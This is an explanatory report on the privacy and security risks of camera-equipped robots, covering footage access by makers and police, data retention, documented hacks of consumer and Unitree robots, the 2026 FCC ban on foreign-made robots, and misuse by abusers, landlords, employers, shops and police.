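The manufacturer's staff may also see what a robot films. Spot's owners can send Boston Dynamics service logs to help it fix faults and improve the product. The logs may include camera images, and the company advises owners to send only images they are comfortable letting its engineers see. Owners can turn off image logging, but they cannot inspect a log before sending it, because only Boston Dynamics can decrypt it.

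Human viewing is part of the service for NEO, a humanoid home robot from 1X. NEO is not cheap at $20,000, but any maker of home robots may share 1X's problem of getting enough footage of real homes to train its AI. If the owner wants help with a complicated chore, an employee in a virtual reality headset controls the robot and sees through its cameras, Fortune (2026) reports. Early buyers have to agree to this, according to Ynetnews' *NEO*, though they can choose the hours, and 1X promises to blur the faces of people who do not want to appear.

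TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers about a robot learning from data in their homes. Of the 870 who responded, 48 were happy with the idea and 340 called it awful (*Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*). The respondents chose to take part, so the results are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

SwitchBot says it never uses customers' cloud images to train AI, and Ring (2025) told the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that it never uses its face data for training either.

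The US Federal Trade Commission found that Ring employees and contractors had "broad and unrestricted" access to customers' videos for years, according to Android Headlines. In a 2023 settlement, Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million for customer refunds and to delete the algorithms and other products derived from videos its staff had reviewed unlawfully. The case concerned home cameras, but it shows that a regulator can make a company delete what it built from footage as well as the footage itself.

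The best-known leak from a home robot also came through contractors. In 2022 journalists revealed that pictures taken by Roomba vacuums, including some of a woman on the toilet, had ended up on social media. The manufacturer, iRobot, had sent the images to Scale AI, a company that pays people around the world to label training data. Entrepreneur magazine reports that workers in Venezuela then posted them in private online groups to get help with the labelling.

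According to Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas*, iRobot confirmed the leaked pictures came from recordings made in 2020 and said the vacuums were test units whose users had signed agreements to share the recordings. iRobot stopped working with the service provider that leaked the pictures. A security firm hired by Mozilla tested a Roomba in 2022 and found no problems. Such a test can show that a robot is hard to break into, but the leaked pictures had already left the robots with iRobot's permission.

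### What police can ask for

Police can obtain recordings only while somebody still has them, and where they are stored affects whom police have to ask. Astro keeps face templates on the robot but saves videos to Ring's cloud. With a court order, police can get footage from inside a home without entering it, as SlashGear's *The Amazon Astro Poses A Huge Privacy Threat* points out. For a home-built robot, police could seize the memory card or order the owner's email provider to hand over the photos.

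Companies may also share data without a court order. Knightscope's policy allows this in response to "governmental requests", which could include informal ones. Police have also asked Ring users directly for their footage.

A search across many cameras would be far more intrusive than a request for one video. In 2025, the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked Ring whether it would be technically able to find every camera that had detected a particular face if police compelled it to. Ring answered "No," but it processes face data in the cloud, so future software might allow such a search without any change to the cameras.

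### Keep the evidence or delete it at once

The simplest way to protect bystanders is to delete every face that does not match the gallery as soon as the comparison ends. If the gallery is a watchlist, this destroys little evidence, because nearly all the deleted faces belong to people the owner is not looking for. But if the robot guards a factory and its gallery holds the people allowed inside, the deleted faces would include intruders, which would defeat the robot's purpose.

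The watchlist robot in the earlier example passes 2,000 people a day and produces about 59 false alerts. If it kept every sighting for 30 days, it would hold 60,000 at any time. If it deleted non-matches immediately and kept only the alerts for 30 days, it would hold fewer than 1,800. The owner could then no longer find listed people the software had missed, or search past sightings for someone added to the list later. Preventing that later search is a large part of the benefit to bystanders.

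Recordings can also protect people. Ryneš's camera helped police identify two suspects, and a person the robot has misidentified may need the video to prove it. An owner who wants to measure the software's error rate needs some pictures to check, including pictures of matches, because an intruder mistaken for an employee sets off no alert. A sample collected with the subjects' consent and deleted afterwards would be enough for this check.

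An audit log of who watched which video can expose an employee who spies on customers. The log does not need to contain any faces, so an owner can keep it for a year and still delete the video after a few days.

The factory robot could reasonably keep photos of unknown people for about three days, which gives the guards time to discover a theft, and save the relevant ones for longer only if something has happened. A business that closes for a two-week holiday could justify a longer period while it is shut. The delivery driver's photo would normally be deleted by the end of the week, if the rule also covered the inbox.

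## Can outsiders watch through a cheap robot or take it over?

Outsiders have broken into robot vacuums, robot dogs and humanoid robots of kinds used at home and at work. Security researchers did most of this to prove that it was possible, but in 2024 strangers took over robot vacuums in several American homes, watched through the cameras and shouted abuse through the speakers. These robots usually cost more than a home-built one, and nobody seems to have tested hobby designs in the same way.

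If a robot has face recognition, as the factory robot does, an intruder who controls it could copy the staff's photos and templates, or add their own face to the gallery so that the robot treats them as an employee. An intruder can also run face recognition on video from robots that only film.

### Why cheap robots are easy to break into

Encryption protects a robot only while outsiders lack the key. Installing one key on every robot is cheaper than giving each its own, but anyone who extracts that key from one machine can send messages that all the others accept. Default passwords cause a similar problem if owners don't change them.

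Manufacturers also reuse software, which saves money but means one mistake can affect a whole range of products. All models from the Chinese robot maker Unitree run software derived from the same code, according to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a record published by Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE.

Many robots also depend on a server that the maker or another company runs. The owner can't inspect the server to see whether it checks who is requesting video. If it doesn't, only the company can fix the problem, though it can often fix it for every robot at once.

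Mayoral-Vilches (2025) writes in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* that flaws in robots stay open for several years on average because makers are slow to take responsibility. More recent figures come from a database launched on 2 December by a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that attackers could exploit 167 of the database's 255 robot flaws over a network without logging in. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127 of the 255 (50%), compared with 90% of flaws in AI software. The database covers only published flaws, so it can't show what share of robots is insecure.

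An attacker who breaks into a home-built robot gets only that robot, because there is no manufacturer's server that could expose thousands of homes at once. But the owner has to choose the passwords, encrypt the video and install the updates. If the owner puts a control page for the robot on the internet without a password, anyone who finds it can watch through the robot and drive it.

### The Go1: live video without a login

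In 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that Unitree had installed a remote access service on its Go1 robot dog without telling owners. Anyone who found the service's web interface could see where the dogs were and, if a dog was online, watch its camera without logging in, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*. If the owner had kept the default password, an intruder could also take full control of the dog.

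Makris and Finisterre confirmed the flaw on each other's robot dogs. They also found that dogs at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon could have been vulnerable at some point, but they did not establish whether anyone had watched through them.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, called the flaw an "intentional" breach of national security. But Makris told Axios that the researchers couldn't tell whether Unitree had meant to create a way in or had just programmed the service badly.

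Unitree said hackers had illegally obtained the management key for a third-party service that connected to the robots. It shut the service down and said its newer models were unaffected. It also said such services are common on robots. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why Unitree hadn't told owners about this one.

### A flaw that could spread from robot to robot

On 20 September 2025, Makris and Finisterre published details of a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi on Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and G1 and H1 humanoids. All four models used the same encryption keys, which were already public, and none properly checked the settings it received. An attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025).

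A hijacked robot could then use Bluetooth to find other Unitree robots nearby and infect them without human help. Bluetooth has a short range, so a robot dog that never leaves one house would probably infect no others. The danger is greater in a laboratory or warehouse with many robots, or when a robot travels. Makris was worried that a British police force had begun testing a Go2.

The researchers had first contacted Unitree in May, but the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after the researchers published the flaw, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out "in the near future". In the meantime, Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and disable Bluetooth, though he said they would have to hack the robot to secure it properly.

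At a December 2025 conference of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, another team reported a flaw in Unitree's cloud service that let them take over any G1 connected to the internet. An attacker using that flaw would not need to be near the robot.

### The G1 flaws of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme published two more ways to take control of the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid. One started over Bluetooth and needed a secret key unique to the target robot. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), Unitree's cloud service gave that key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking whether they owned the robot.

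Laflamme says this attack could also spread between robots. His test on two G1s in one room showed that one robot can infect another, but not how far an infection would spread in practice.

Unitree responded better this time. In July, before Laflamme published, it added the missing ownership check, which blocks the attack as he demonstrated it. An attacker who already had a robot's key could still get past the check, so the robots also needed new software. The Hacker News could not confirm a fixed version in late August. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Unitree released one on 1 September, but that Laflamme has not tested it. He praised the company's security team and received $6,700 in rewards for his work.

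Unitree's other robots still have security flaws. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed a critical one in the Go2, though nobody is known to have exploited it.

### What the G1 sends to its maker

Several press reports have said that the G1 sends sound and video to China. The study behind them doesn't establish this.

Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, recorded a G1 robot's telemetry for ten minutes on 9 September 2025. Telemetry is the data that a device sends automatically to its maker or another server. The robot sent a report of about 4.5 kilobytes every five minutes, covering the battery, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of each joint, which services were running, and how much processing power, memory and storage they used. A ten-minute recording contains only two or three reports, and each is far too small to hold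 a sharp photo.

The team also found that the robot's microphones and camera fed data to its internal software, and that the robot had software for streaming video to the cloud. They inferred that the robot could be used to spy on its surroundings, but wrote that their limited inspection "didn't allow us to confirm this".

The question remains open because the team measured about 1.03 megabits a second on the main connection. At that rate, the robot would have sent about 77 megabytes in ten minutes, thousands of times more than the reports contained and enough for compressed video. The rate may apply only to short bursts, or the robot may have sent other data that the team did not decode. The team doesn't explain the difference. A longer test that decoded all the traffic could settle the question.

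The press reports may have relied on Mayoral-Vilches's longer report, whose abstract says the robot's transmissions included audio and visual data. Ammon News' headline, *Unitree humanoid robots send data to China every 5 minutes*, fits the evidence, but a reader could easily assume that the data included video. IEEE Spectrum was more careful, writing that the data could "potentially" include video.

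The study also found that the G1 sends sound, video and lidar data unencrypted over its local network, so someone already on that network could intercept it, whether or not any data reaches China. The team warns that Chinese law could give the state access to the data that does leave the building.

The team calls the G1's security the most mature it has seen in a commercial robot, which suggests that other robots are less secure. But the paper's comparison table credits the G1 with having no built-in secrets, while its text describes built-in keys shared by every unit. Mayoral-Vilches also has a commercial interest, because he founded Alias Robotics, which develops the kind of AI security software that the paper recommends.

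### Strangers in robot vacuums

The clearest cases of real misuse involve robot vacuums made by the Chinese company Ecovacs. In one week in May 2024, intruders took over at least three of its Deebot X2 vacuums, in Minnesota, Texas and California, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets*. One belonged to Daniel Swenson, a Minnesota lawyer. ABC News' *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024) reports that he heard noises like a broken radio signal, opened the app and saw that a stranger was using the live camera and remote control.

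Ecovacs attributed the break-in to credential stuffing, according to OECD's *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025). Credential stuffing means trying passwords leaked from other websites. But PC Gamer reports that the abuse continued after Swenson changed his password and stopped only when he switched the vacuum off. A leaked password could still explain this if the system left the intruder logged in.

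The X2 also had its own security flaw. In October 2024, Australian reporters used it to take photos through a robot's camera from outside the building, with the owner's consent (Fell, 2024, *We hacked a robot vacuum, and could watch live through its camera*). Ecovacs had received a warning about its vacuums' security in 2023, and it promised an update for the X2 in November 2024. It is unclear whether the intruders in May used this flaw.

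A case in February 2026 exposed far more homes. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller. With help from an AI coding assistant, he extracted the digital token that proved he owned it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that DJI's servers then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could have watched and listened inside those homes and seen their floor plans.

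DJI said it had found the problem itself in late January and sent out two automatic fixes in early February, according to the radio station Star 101.9. TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* reported at first that the flaw was not fully fixed. A post dated 11 February, quoted in Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, said it had been fully fixed and that over 10,000 robots had been exposed. Nobody has established whether anyone else used the flaw first. The Romo costs about $2,000, so a higher price did not prevent the mistake.

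Shark's vacuums had a similar weakness. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that a researcher known as tokay0 bought two and used a digital certificate from one to control the other. On models with a camera, he could see live video. Over 24 hours, he saw about 674,000 vacuums on the network send replies linked to the feature he had used, though he did not break into them. Shark's maker fixed the problem on its servers in July 2026, and there is no public evidence that criminals had exploited it.

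### The US ban on new foreign-made robots

The US government responded to these risks by restricting imports. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that the government considers a threat to national security. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the US, and devices on the list can't get it.

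The name suggests humanoids and robot dogs, but the definition is much broader. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) sets out the conditions, all of which a robot must meet:

- It moves on the ground.
- It operates at a distance from a person, using commands or sensor data.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (about two kilograms), including any docking station.
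- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second, and software that controls functions such as navigation or data collection.

The FCC has confirmed that its robot ban covers foreign-made robot vacuums, according to Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban*. Drones have a separate entry on the FCC's list, and the robot rule excludes cars, certain medical devices and fixed industrial robots.

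A robot counts as foreign-made unless it is manufactured in the US and American parts make up more than 65% of the cost of its components. The parts requirement generally doesn't apply to off-the-shelf products. The maker's nationality doesn't matter, so a robot that an American company makes in Germany counts as foreign-made. Makers can apply to the Department of War for an exemption until 1 January 2028, but must submit a plan to manufacture in the US.

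According to the FCC (2026), the ban does not affect robots people already own or models the agency had previously authorised. It also does not restrict purchases or use by the federal government. The table shows how these rules apply to some typical cases.

| Robot | Effect of the FCC decision |
|---|---|
| New foreign-made camera vacuum weighing 4 kg | Its maker can't sell it in the US without an exemption |
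| Foreign-made robot dog, model authorised in 2025 | Shops can keep selling it, and owners can keep using it |
| Off-the-shelf robot made in the US from Chinese parts | Probably none |
| Foreign-made robot bought by a federal agency | None |
| Home-built robot weighing 1.5 kg | None, because it is under the weight limit |

Hobbyists can also keep buying foreign parts. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes that the decision does not list components separately.

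### Does the ban address the right risk?

Supporters can point to past incidents. The government's security assessment cites the Go1 service, the Bluetooth flaw of September 2025 and the 2026 break-in that exposed thousands of home robots, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). The assessment warns that hostile actors could use robots to watch Americans, or take control of them remotely. Fixing individual flaws doesn't remove that risk if a foreign government can pressure the company that runs the servers and writes the updates.

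Some members of Congress want to go further. WFMD reports that Senator Tom Cotton backs a bill that would close a gap left by the FCC by stopping federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots from companies tied to foreign adversaries. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Jennifer McClellan sponsor the GUARD Act, which would require security agencies to assess humanoids and robot dogs from foreign adversaries. McClellan argues that risky communications equipment should be kept out of homes, offices and public spaces, according to New Kerala (2026).

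The main objection is that a robot's country of manufacture is a poor guide to its security. A well-protected Japanese robot needs an exemption that a badly protected American one doesn't. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports, for example, that anyone on the internal Wi-Fi of the Vision 60, a robot dog from the American company Ghost Robotics, could watch its cameras and steer it without logging in, and that INCIBE knew of no fix.

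The rule can also leave open the foreign access that worries its supporters. Sidley points out that whether a robot counts as foreign-made doesn't depend on where it was designed. A robot built in the US could therefore run software written and updated in China. The Department of War asks where the software comes from, but only when a maker applies for an exemption.

Critics also worry that the ban could make existing robots less safe. Under the FCC's normal rules, makers can't change equipment on the Covered List, even to fix a security flaw. On the day of the decision, the FCC waived this rule for software updates until at least 1 January 2029. Hardware changes still need a separate waiver. The FCC granted the first one for a robot in October, according to *Covered List Roundup*, by the law firm Wiley.

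Buyers will probably have fewer robots to choose from. In *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, Morrison Foerster predicts significant near-term disruption, especially for companies that depend on Chinese suppliers, which it considers unlikely to get exemptions. Robot imports could fall as drone imports did. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese exports of civilian drones to the US fell 60% to 70% from a year earlier after the FCC listed foreign-made drones in December 2025.

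The supporters' case is strongest for new robots whose makers answer to a hostile government. Requiring secure passwords, server checks and prompt updates would protect households from criminals more directly, because failures in these protections caused the break-ins and can occur in a robot from any country.

Neither the ban nor better security would restrict what an owner does with face recognition. Someone who wants to track a neighbour can use an American robot, a foreign model already on sale, or a home-built machine under the weight limit.

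## How could private owners misuse such a robot?

A private owner could use a robot to follow a partner around the house, check who stays overnight with a tenant, or time an employee's breaks. People have already done similar things with fixed cameras. There is much less evidence of misuse with robots, and no documented case seems to involve a home-built robot with face recognition.

### Partners, former partners and stalkers

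Abusers already use home cameras to control their partners. For *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail*, Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023) interviewed three survivors of domestic abuse and 17 people who support survivors. Thirteen of the 20 described cameras that an abuser had hidden in the survivor's home. Eleven described spying through cameras the survivor knew about, often bought by the household for an ordinary reason such as watching a pet. Four described abusers who had moved out, sometimes because of a restraining order, but could still watch through the cameras.

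These numbers do not show how common such abuse is, because the sample was small and mostly from the US Midwest, and four participants took part in the same group discussion.

If a survivor goes into another room to make a phone call, a robot can follow her there unless she shuts the door. An abuser who has moved out but kept the password could drive the robot around her home and talk to her through its speaker. Some abusers in the study already used alarm and garage-door logs to see when a survivor left or came home. Face recognition would also tell an abuser who visits her, which those logs don't show.

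Nobody seems to have documented domestic abuse involving a robot. Winkle and Mulvihill (2024), in *Anticipating the Use of Robots in Domestic Abuse*, list ways it could happen. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) summarises some of them: an abuser could use a robot to watch or act on his behalf, or could damage a robot his partner is fond of. The University of Bristol's *Exploring Robots and Gendered Harm* calls the list "horizon-scanning", so these are predictions.

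A robot is badly suited to secret spying because it is visible and makes noise. Abusers can already follow someone outside the home with hidden trackers, which 14 of the 20 participants had come across. A robot would be more useful to an abuser who wants his partner to know he is watching.

### Landlords

Landlords have recently put dozens of patrol robots into blocks of flats. In Atlanta, Undaunted supplies robot dogs that people steer remotely. Its chief executive told Urbanize Atlanta in 2026 that it had almost 90 in service. Its clients include Balfour Residential, with eight properties, and Columbia Residential, which was about to start using the robots at four. One complex has a robot dog inside its gate and another outside, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *It was pretty cool*. At a different complex, an operator in Bogotá controls a robot dog called Beth, which the owner says can reach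 any part of the property within a minute (FOX 5 Atlanta's *AI-powered crimefighting dog 'Beth' patrols Atlanta apartment complex*).

Unlike fixed cameras, these robots can follow people. According to Undaunted, one at a Columbia property tracked two suspected car thieves and led police to their hiding place. An operator could follow a tenant's guest in the same way. Some tenants are glad to have the robots, including one quoted in IBTimes UK's *New Robotic Security 'Dog' Patrols Atlanta* who feels safer and no longer hears gunshots.

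None of these reports mentions face recognition. Wingate City Lights, an Atlanta complex for older people, has two Knightscope K5 robots that may offer it. A Knightscope executive told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the K5 can identify people by their faces and mobile phones by their wireless signals. A tenant who covered her face could therefore still be recognisable by her phone. The newspaper doesn't report whether the managers use either feature.

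A landlord could use such a robot to look for lease violations. Many leases limit overnight guests, and a landlord could learn from a log like the invented one of Dana's week that she had a guest overnight. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that public housing officials in New Bedford, Massachusetts, had done this with fixed cameras, using software to search recordings from the doorways of residents suspected of breaking guest rules.

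A robot could extend that search to corridors and laundry rooms without cameras. It could also record which tenants attend a meeting about the rent. No landlord is known to have used a robot either way, but the New Bedford case makes the first use easy to believe. Tenants in cheap housing would suffer most because they can't easily move. Columbia, for example, has a waiting list for its affordable flats, according to Columbia Residential's *In the News*.

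### Employers

*Robots are your new office security guard* (Kingson, 2023) describes five-foot-tall robots already patrolling offices, where they check hallways for broken fire alarms and suspicious activity. If a patrol robot also recognises employees, as the factory robot does, the employer could use its log to check who was at their desk.

The robot's recognition log would be an unreliable record of employees' attendance. If the robot passed a desk every 20 minutes during an eight-hour day and failed to recognise the employee 10% of the time, it would miss her on average on 2.4 of its 24 passes, even if she never left her chair. An employer who docked her pay for those apparent absences would be penalising her for the software's errors.

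The evidence that cameras harm workers is stronger for private homes. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 domestic workers in the UK, such as nannies and cleaners, about their employers' smart cameras and speakers. A live-in nanny said that an earlier employer had put cameras in her bedroom. She also said she had seen a colleague get slapped after the employer watched the colleague use her phone on camera. Several participants felt unable to refuse surveillance because they might lose their job or visa.

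Another worker described a camera that turned to face her while she held a crying baby. That camera could only rotate, but a robot could follow her into the kitchen during her break. One participant wanted a break area that monitoring devices could not enter without the workers' consent. An employer with fixed cameras can provide one by leaving a room without a camera, but if the employer has a robot, workers have to trust that nobody will drive it in.

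Some workers also saw benefits in the cameras, which could prove that they had done their job well or settle a disagreement with a child about what had happened. The team heard only the workers' side and did not inspect any devices. None of the cases involved a robot.

### Shops and the Rite Aid case

The US Federal Trade Commission's case against Rite Aid shows how a shop can harm its customers with face recognition. According to the FTC, the pharmacy chain used face recognition with fixed cameras in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 without telling customers. Its watchlist held tens of thousands of people it suspected of shoplifting or other offences.

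The FTC alleges that the company told its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". Many of the photos were of poor quality, including screenshots from security cameras and pictures taken on employees' phones. The software sent employees an alert when it found a match. Most entries on the list carried the instruction "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.

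Over five days, a single photo triggered more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops from New York to Seattle. Another photo, added in the Bronx in May 2020, triggered over 1,000 alerts in the following months, 99% of them from the Los Angeles area. Employees acting on false alerts followed customers, searched them and accused them of theft, sometimes in front of their children. Some customers had to leave without their medicine.

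The FTC says false alerts were more likely in Rite Aid shops in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group. EPIC's *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies* adds that Rite Aid used the system disproportionately in areas where white people were not the largest group. Customers in those areas therefore faced more scanning and more errors.

Rite Aid agreed to settle in December 2023, so these allegations never went to trial. The company told VentureBeat that it had piloted the system in a limited number of shops and had stopped using it more than three years earlier. Rite Aid was disputing how widely it had used the system, but its reply doesn't explain how one person could set off alerts in 130 shops.

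The settlement bans Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. The company must delete the photos and any algorithms it developed from them. If it uses another biometric surveillance system later, it must notify the people it enrols and investigate their complaints.

A shop that put the same software on a robot could have it follow a flagged customer through the aisles and accuse them out loud. The shop would gain little accuracy, since a fixed camera at a well-lit entrance takes better pictures. At Rite Aid, an employee could at least look at the customer and decide that the alert was wrong, but a robot that acted on alerts automatically would remove that check.

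Some security robots already order people to leave. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* describes one at a development in Tempe, Arizona, that told an onlooker to "leave the premises". A video of him outwitting the robot went viral. Nothing in the account suggests that it recognised his face.

### Neighbourhood groups and the San Francisco shelter

A neighbourhood group could share the cost of a robot with face recognition and send it along stretches of pavement that its members' doorbell cameras don't cover, though there seems to be no documented case of a group buying one. If every member could add photos to a shared watchlist, they might do so as carelessly as Rite Aid did. A member with a grudge could add a former partner or a neighbour's teenage son. The robot would most often scan people who spend a lot of time on the street, such as delivery workers and homeless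 people.

In the closest real case, the San Francisco SPCA, an animal shelter, rented a Knightscope robot in 2017, and a widely shared report said it was using the robot to deter homeless people from camping nearby. Knightscope denied this, saying the robot was there only to "serve and protect the SPCA" (Morris (2017), in *San Francisco Security Robot Fired After Public Outcry*). The shelter said vandalism and theft had declined since the robot arrived. City officials had already told the shelter to stop using the robot on pavements without approval. After receiving hundreds of messages calling for violence and vandalism against it, the shelter gave up the robot.

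Morris doesn't mention face recognition, and the robot did not need it to drive people away. Like a fixed camera, a robot can film someone sleeping on a pavement, but it can also keep rolling past and take up the space. The shelter and its critics disagreed about the robot's purpose, but it would have passed people in tents either way.

### How a photo of a stranger becomes a name

A watchlist works only for people whose photos the owner already has, but public face search services remove that limit. A service such as PimEyes collects pictures from public websites, computes a template for each face and stores it with the page's address. When somebody uploads a photo, the service returns the pictures with the most similar faces, with links to the pages they came from. The person's name usually comes from the linked page, such as a staff directory or a local news story.

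An owner can try to identify someone by searching online with a photo from any robot that films. This requires neither a gallery of known faces nor face recognition on the robot. The search fails if the person has no pictures online or if none of them appears near a name.

A face search service can also return the wrong person. If its index holds a billion faces and the false match rate is one in a million, a single search produces about 1,000 false matches. The service can list the most similar faces first, but the user still has to choose among them. A user who chooses wrongly could blame someone who lives in another country and has never been near the robot.

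In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, showed that some strangers can be identified from video within minutes. They streamed video from Meta's camera glasses to a computer, which sent images of faces to a search service. A language model then extracted names from the results, and other websites supplied details such as home addresses. The students tried the system on classmates and on strangers on public transport, but did not test how often the names were right. They did not release the code.

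Meta has since worked on face recognition for the glasses. It planned to introduce the feature, called Name Tag, at a conference for blind people before offering it to everyone, according to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses*. In June 2026 WIRED found much of the software in an app installed on more than 50 million phones. Meta had never switched the feature on for the public. It removed the code a day after the report, and a spokesman described the feature as exploratory (Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026)).

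Name Tag compared faces with a database on the user's own phone. *Meta Deletes Face-Recognition System From Its Smart Glasses App After WIRED Report* explains that Name Tag also cropped and stored the faces it failed to recognise, for later processing. Unlike the students' system, it did not search the web for a stranger's name, and neither does the face recognition in Ring and Google doorbells.

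### Does a low price make misuse worse?

*Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece* (Angelo, 2026) reports that data centres use the robots as guards. A home-built robot costs only about $117, and camera glasses start at $299, according to Kaspersky's *Meta vs. privacy*.

| Device | Price | Who else is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Robot dog at a data centre | $300,000 | A supplier |
| Knightscope patrol robot | $21,000 a year (quoted to an airport) | Knightscope |
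| Two Undaunted robot dogs | $3,000 a month | Undaunted's operators |
| Meta camera glasses | From $299 | Meta |
| Home-built robot | About $117 | Nobody |
| The same computer and camera without wheels or battery | About $74 | Nobody |

A low price arguably changes the risk in two ways. More people can afford a robot, including those with bad intentions. A home-built robot also has no company responsible for it, so no contract limits its use and nobody audits it. Anyone it misidentifies has to find the owner before they can complain.

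A company's involvement guarantees little. Rite Aid's first supplier refused to promise that its software was accurate, and Rite Aid used it anyway. The FTC also alleges that Rite Aid kept no accurate records of what happened after alerts. But regulators and journalists could put pressure on a company they could name. The FTC obtained a ban and the deletion of photos. Meta removed its code from millions of phones within a day, but nobody can recall a program that hobbyists have already copied.

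A company can also build in protection for the person being watched. Stephenson and colleagues found that Apple's AirTags were the only trackers or cameras in the cases they studied that were designed to alert victims to their presence, though the warnings did not reach everyone. An abuser who builds his own robot can leave such warnings out. But a company can harm far more people than any hobbyist could. If Meta had switched on Name Tag, one update could have brought face recognition to a very large number of glasses.

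The main counterargument is that cheaper devices already allow most of this misuse. Nearly everyone has a phone that can photograph a stranger for a face search. *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025) cites a survey of online shops that found over 2,000 devices usable for spying on a partner, many advertised for that purpose. A home-built fixed camera can run the same face recognition as the robot for $43 less and, like the robot, has no company behind it.

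This reply is convincing when the misuse is identifying strangers or filming people secretly. A victim might even be able to follow a robot home to its owner.

The reply is weaker when the victim lives or works with the owner and copes by knowing where the cameras are, because a robot's camera moves. Price also matters. Few abusive partners would lease a patrol robot for $21,000 a year, but many could afford a $117 one. Most of them couldn't build it, though, and would be more likely to use a robot vacuum with a camera, which may already be in the home and, unlike a self-built robot, has a manufacturer.

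Most cheap robots still need a person to steer them, and even Undaunted has a human operator for every robot that confronts someone. A cheap robot that could follow a chosen person by itself would be a much bigger change, since no phone or fixed camera can do that.

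## What do police and governments do with these robots, and does it work?

Police use robots to patrol car parks, stations and housing areas, to direct traffic and to look inside dangerous places. Nobody seems to have published a controlled study of whether patrol robots reduce crime. Only a few of these robots are known to recognise faces, but police use face recognition widely with fixed cameras and phones, so most evidence of harm comes from those uses.

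### Which police robots recognise faces

Dubai's police advertise face recognition on their patrol robot, the DPR2. In *Dubai Police robot patrol can identify wanted people and vehicles*, Ali describes a four-wheeled electric robot that drives itself, compares faces with those of wanted people and reads number plates. It also looks for knives, street fights and thefts, and alerts the police operations room. The police showed the latest version at a summit in November 2026 and say it is particularly suited to residential neighbourhoods, but they gave no figures for accuracy or arrests.

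Chinese cities use police robots mainly for traffic. Hangzhou has had 15 on duty since May 2026, and they warn e-bike riders without helmets and pedestrians who cross against the signal (CP24, *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers*, 2026). Popa (2026) explains in *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* that the robot sends a record of each violation to a police centre, where an officer decides what to do. Neither account mentions face recognition.

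Robot dogs, wheeled robots and humanoids have patrolled alongside officers in Chengdu since June 2025, Newsgd reports. Police in Wenzhou tested a 125-kilogram robotic ball that can carry net guns and tear spray, according to Global Times' *Chinese researchers develop amphibious spherical robot assisting in police patrol* (2024). Biometric Update's *China testing AI-powered police-ball that looks like a battle droid* says the ball reportedly recognises faces, which Global Times does not mention.

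The police in Huntington Park, California, leased a Knightscope K5 robot that could check faces against a "blacklist" and alert officers to a match. The police documents used for MuckRock's *Huntington Park's new “RoboCop” stores pedestrians' faces, scans license plates* gave no criteria for putting somebody on the list. It is unclear whether the police ever used the feature.

In 2023, New York's mayor, Eric Adams, announced a K5 robot for the Times Square subway station and said it would not use face recognition. It would record video but not sound, he said in remarks published by the City of New York. Privacy campaigners feared that police could run the video through the face recognition systems they already had, according to Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot—for now*. Adams's promise about the robot did not rule that out.

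US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) wants to buy Spot robot dogs. The Next Web's *ICE plans to buy Boston Dynamics robot dogs without running a competition* (2026) found that the agency's August 2026 purchasing record was a forecast, not a contract. ICE said the robots were for inspection and hazard assessment, and it has also published draft specifications for them, Fortune (2026) reports. Privacy advocates asked whether the dogs would use face recognition, but FedScoop's *ICE plans for robodogs met with concern by privacy experts* includes no answer from ICE. Boston Dynamics told FedScoop that the four robot dogs guarding World Cup sites in 2026 did not have face recognition.

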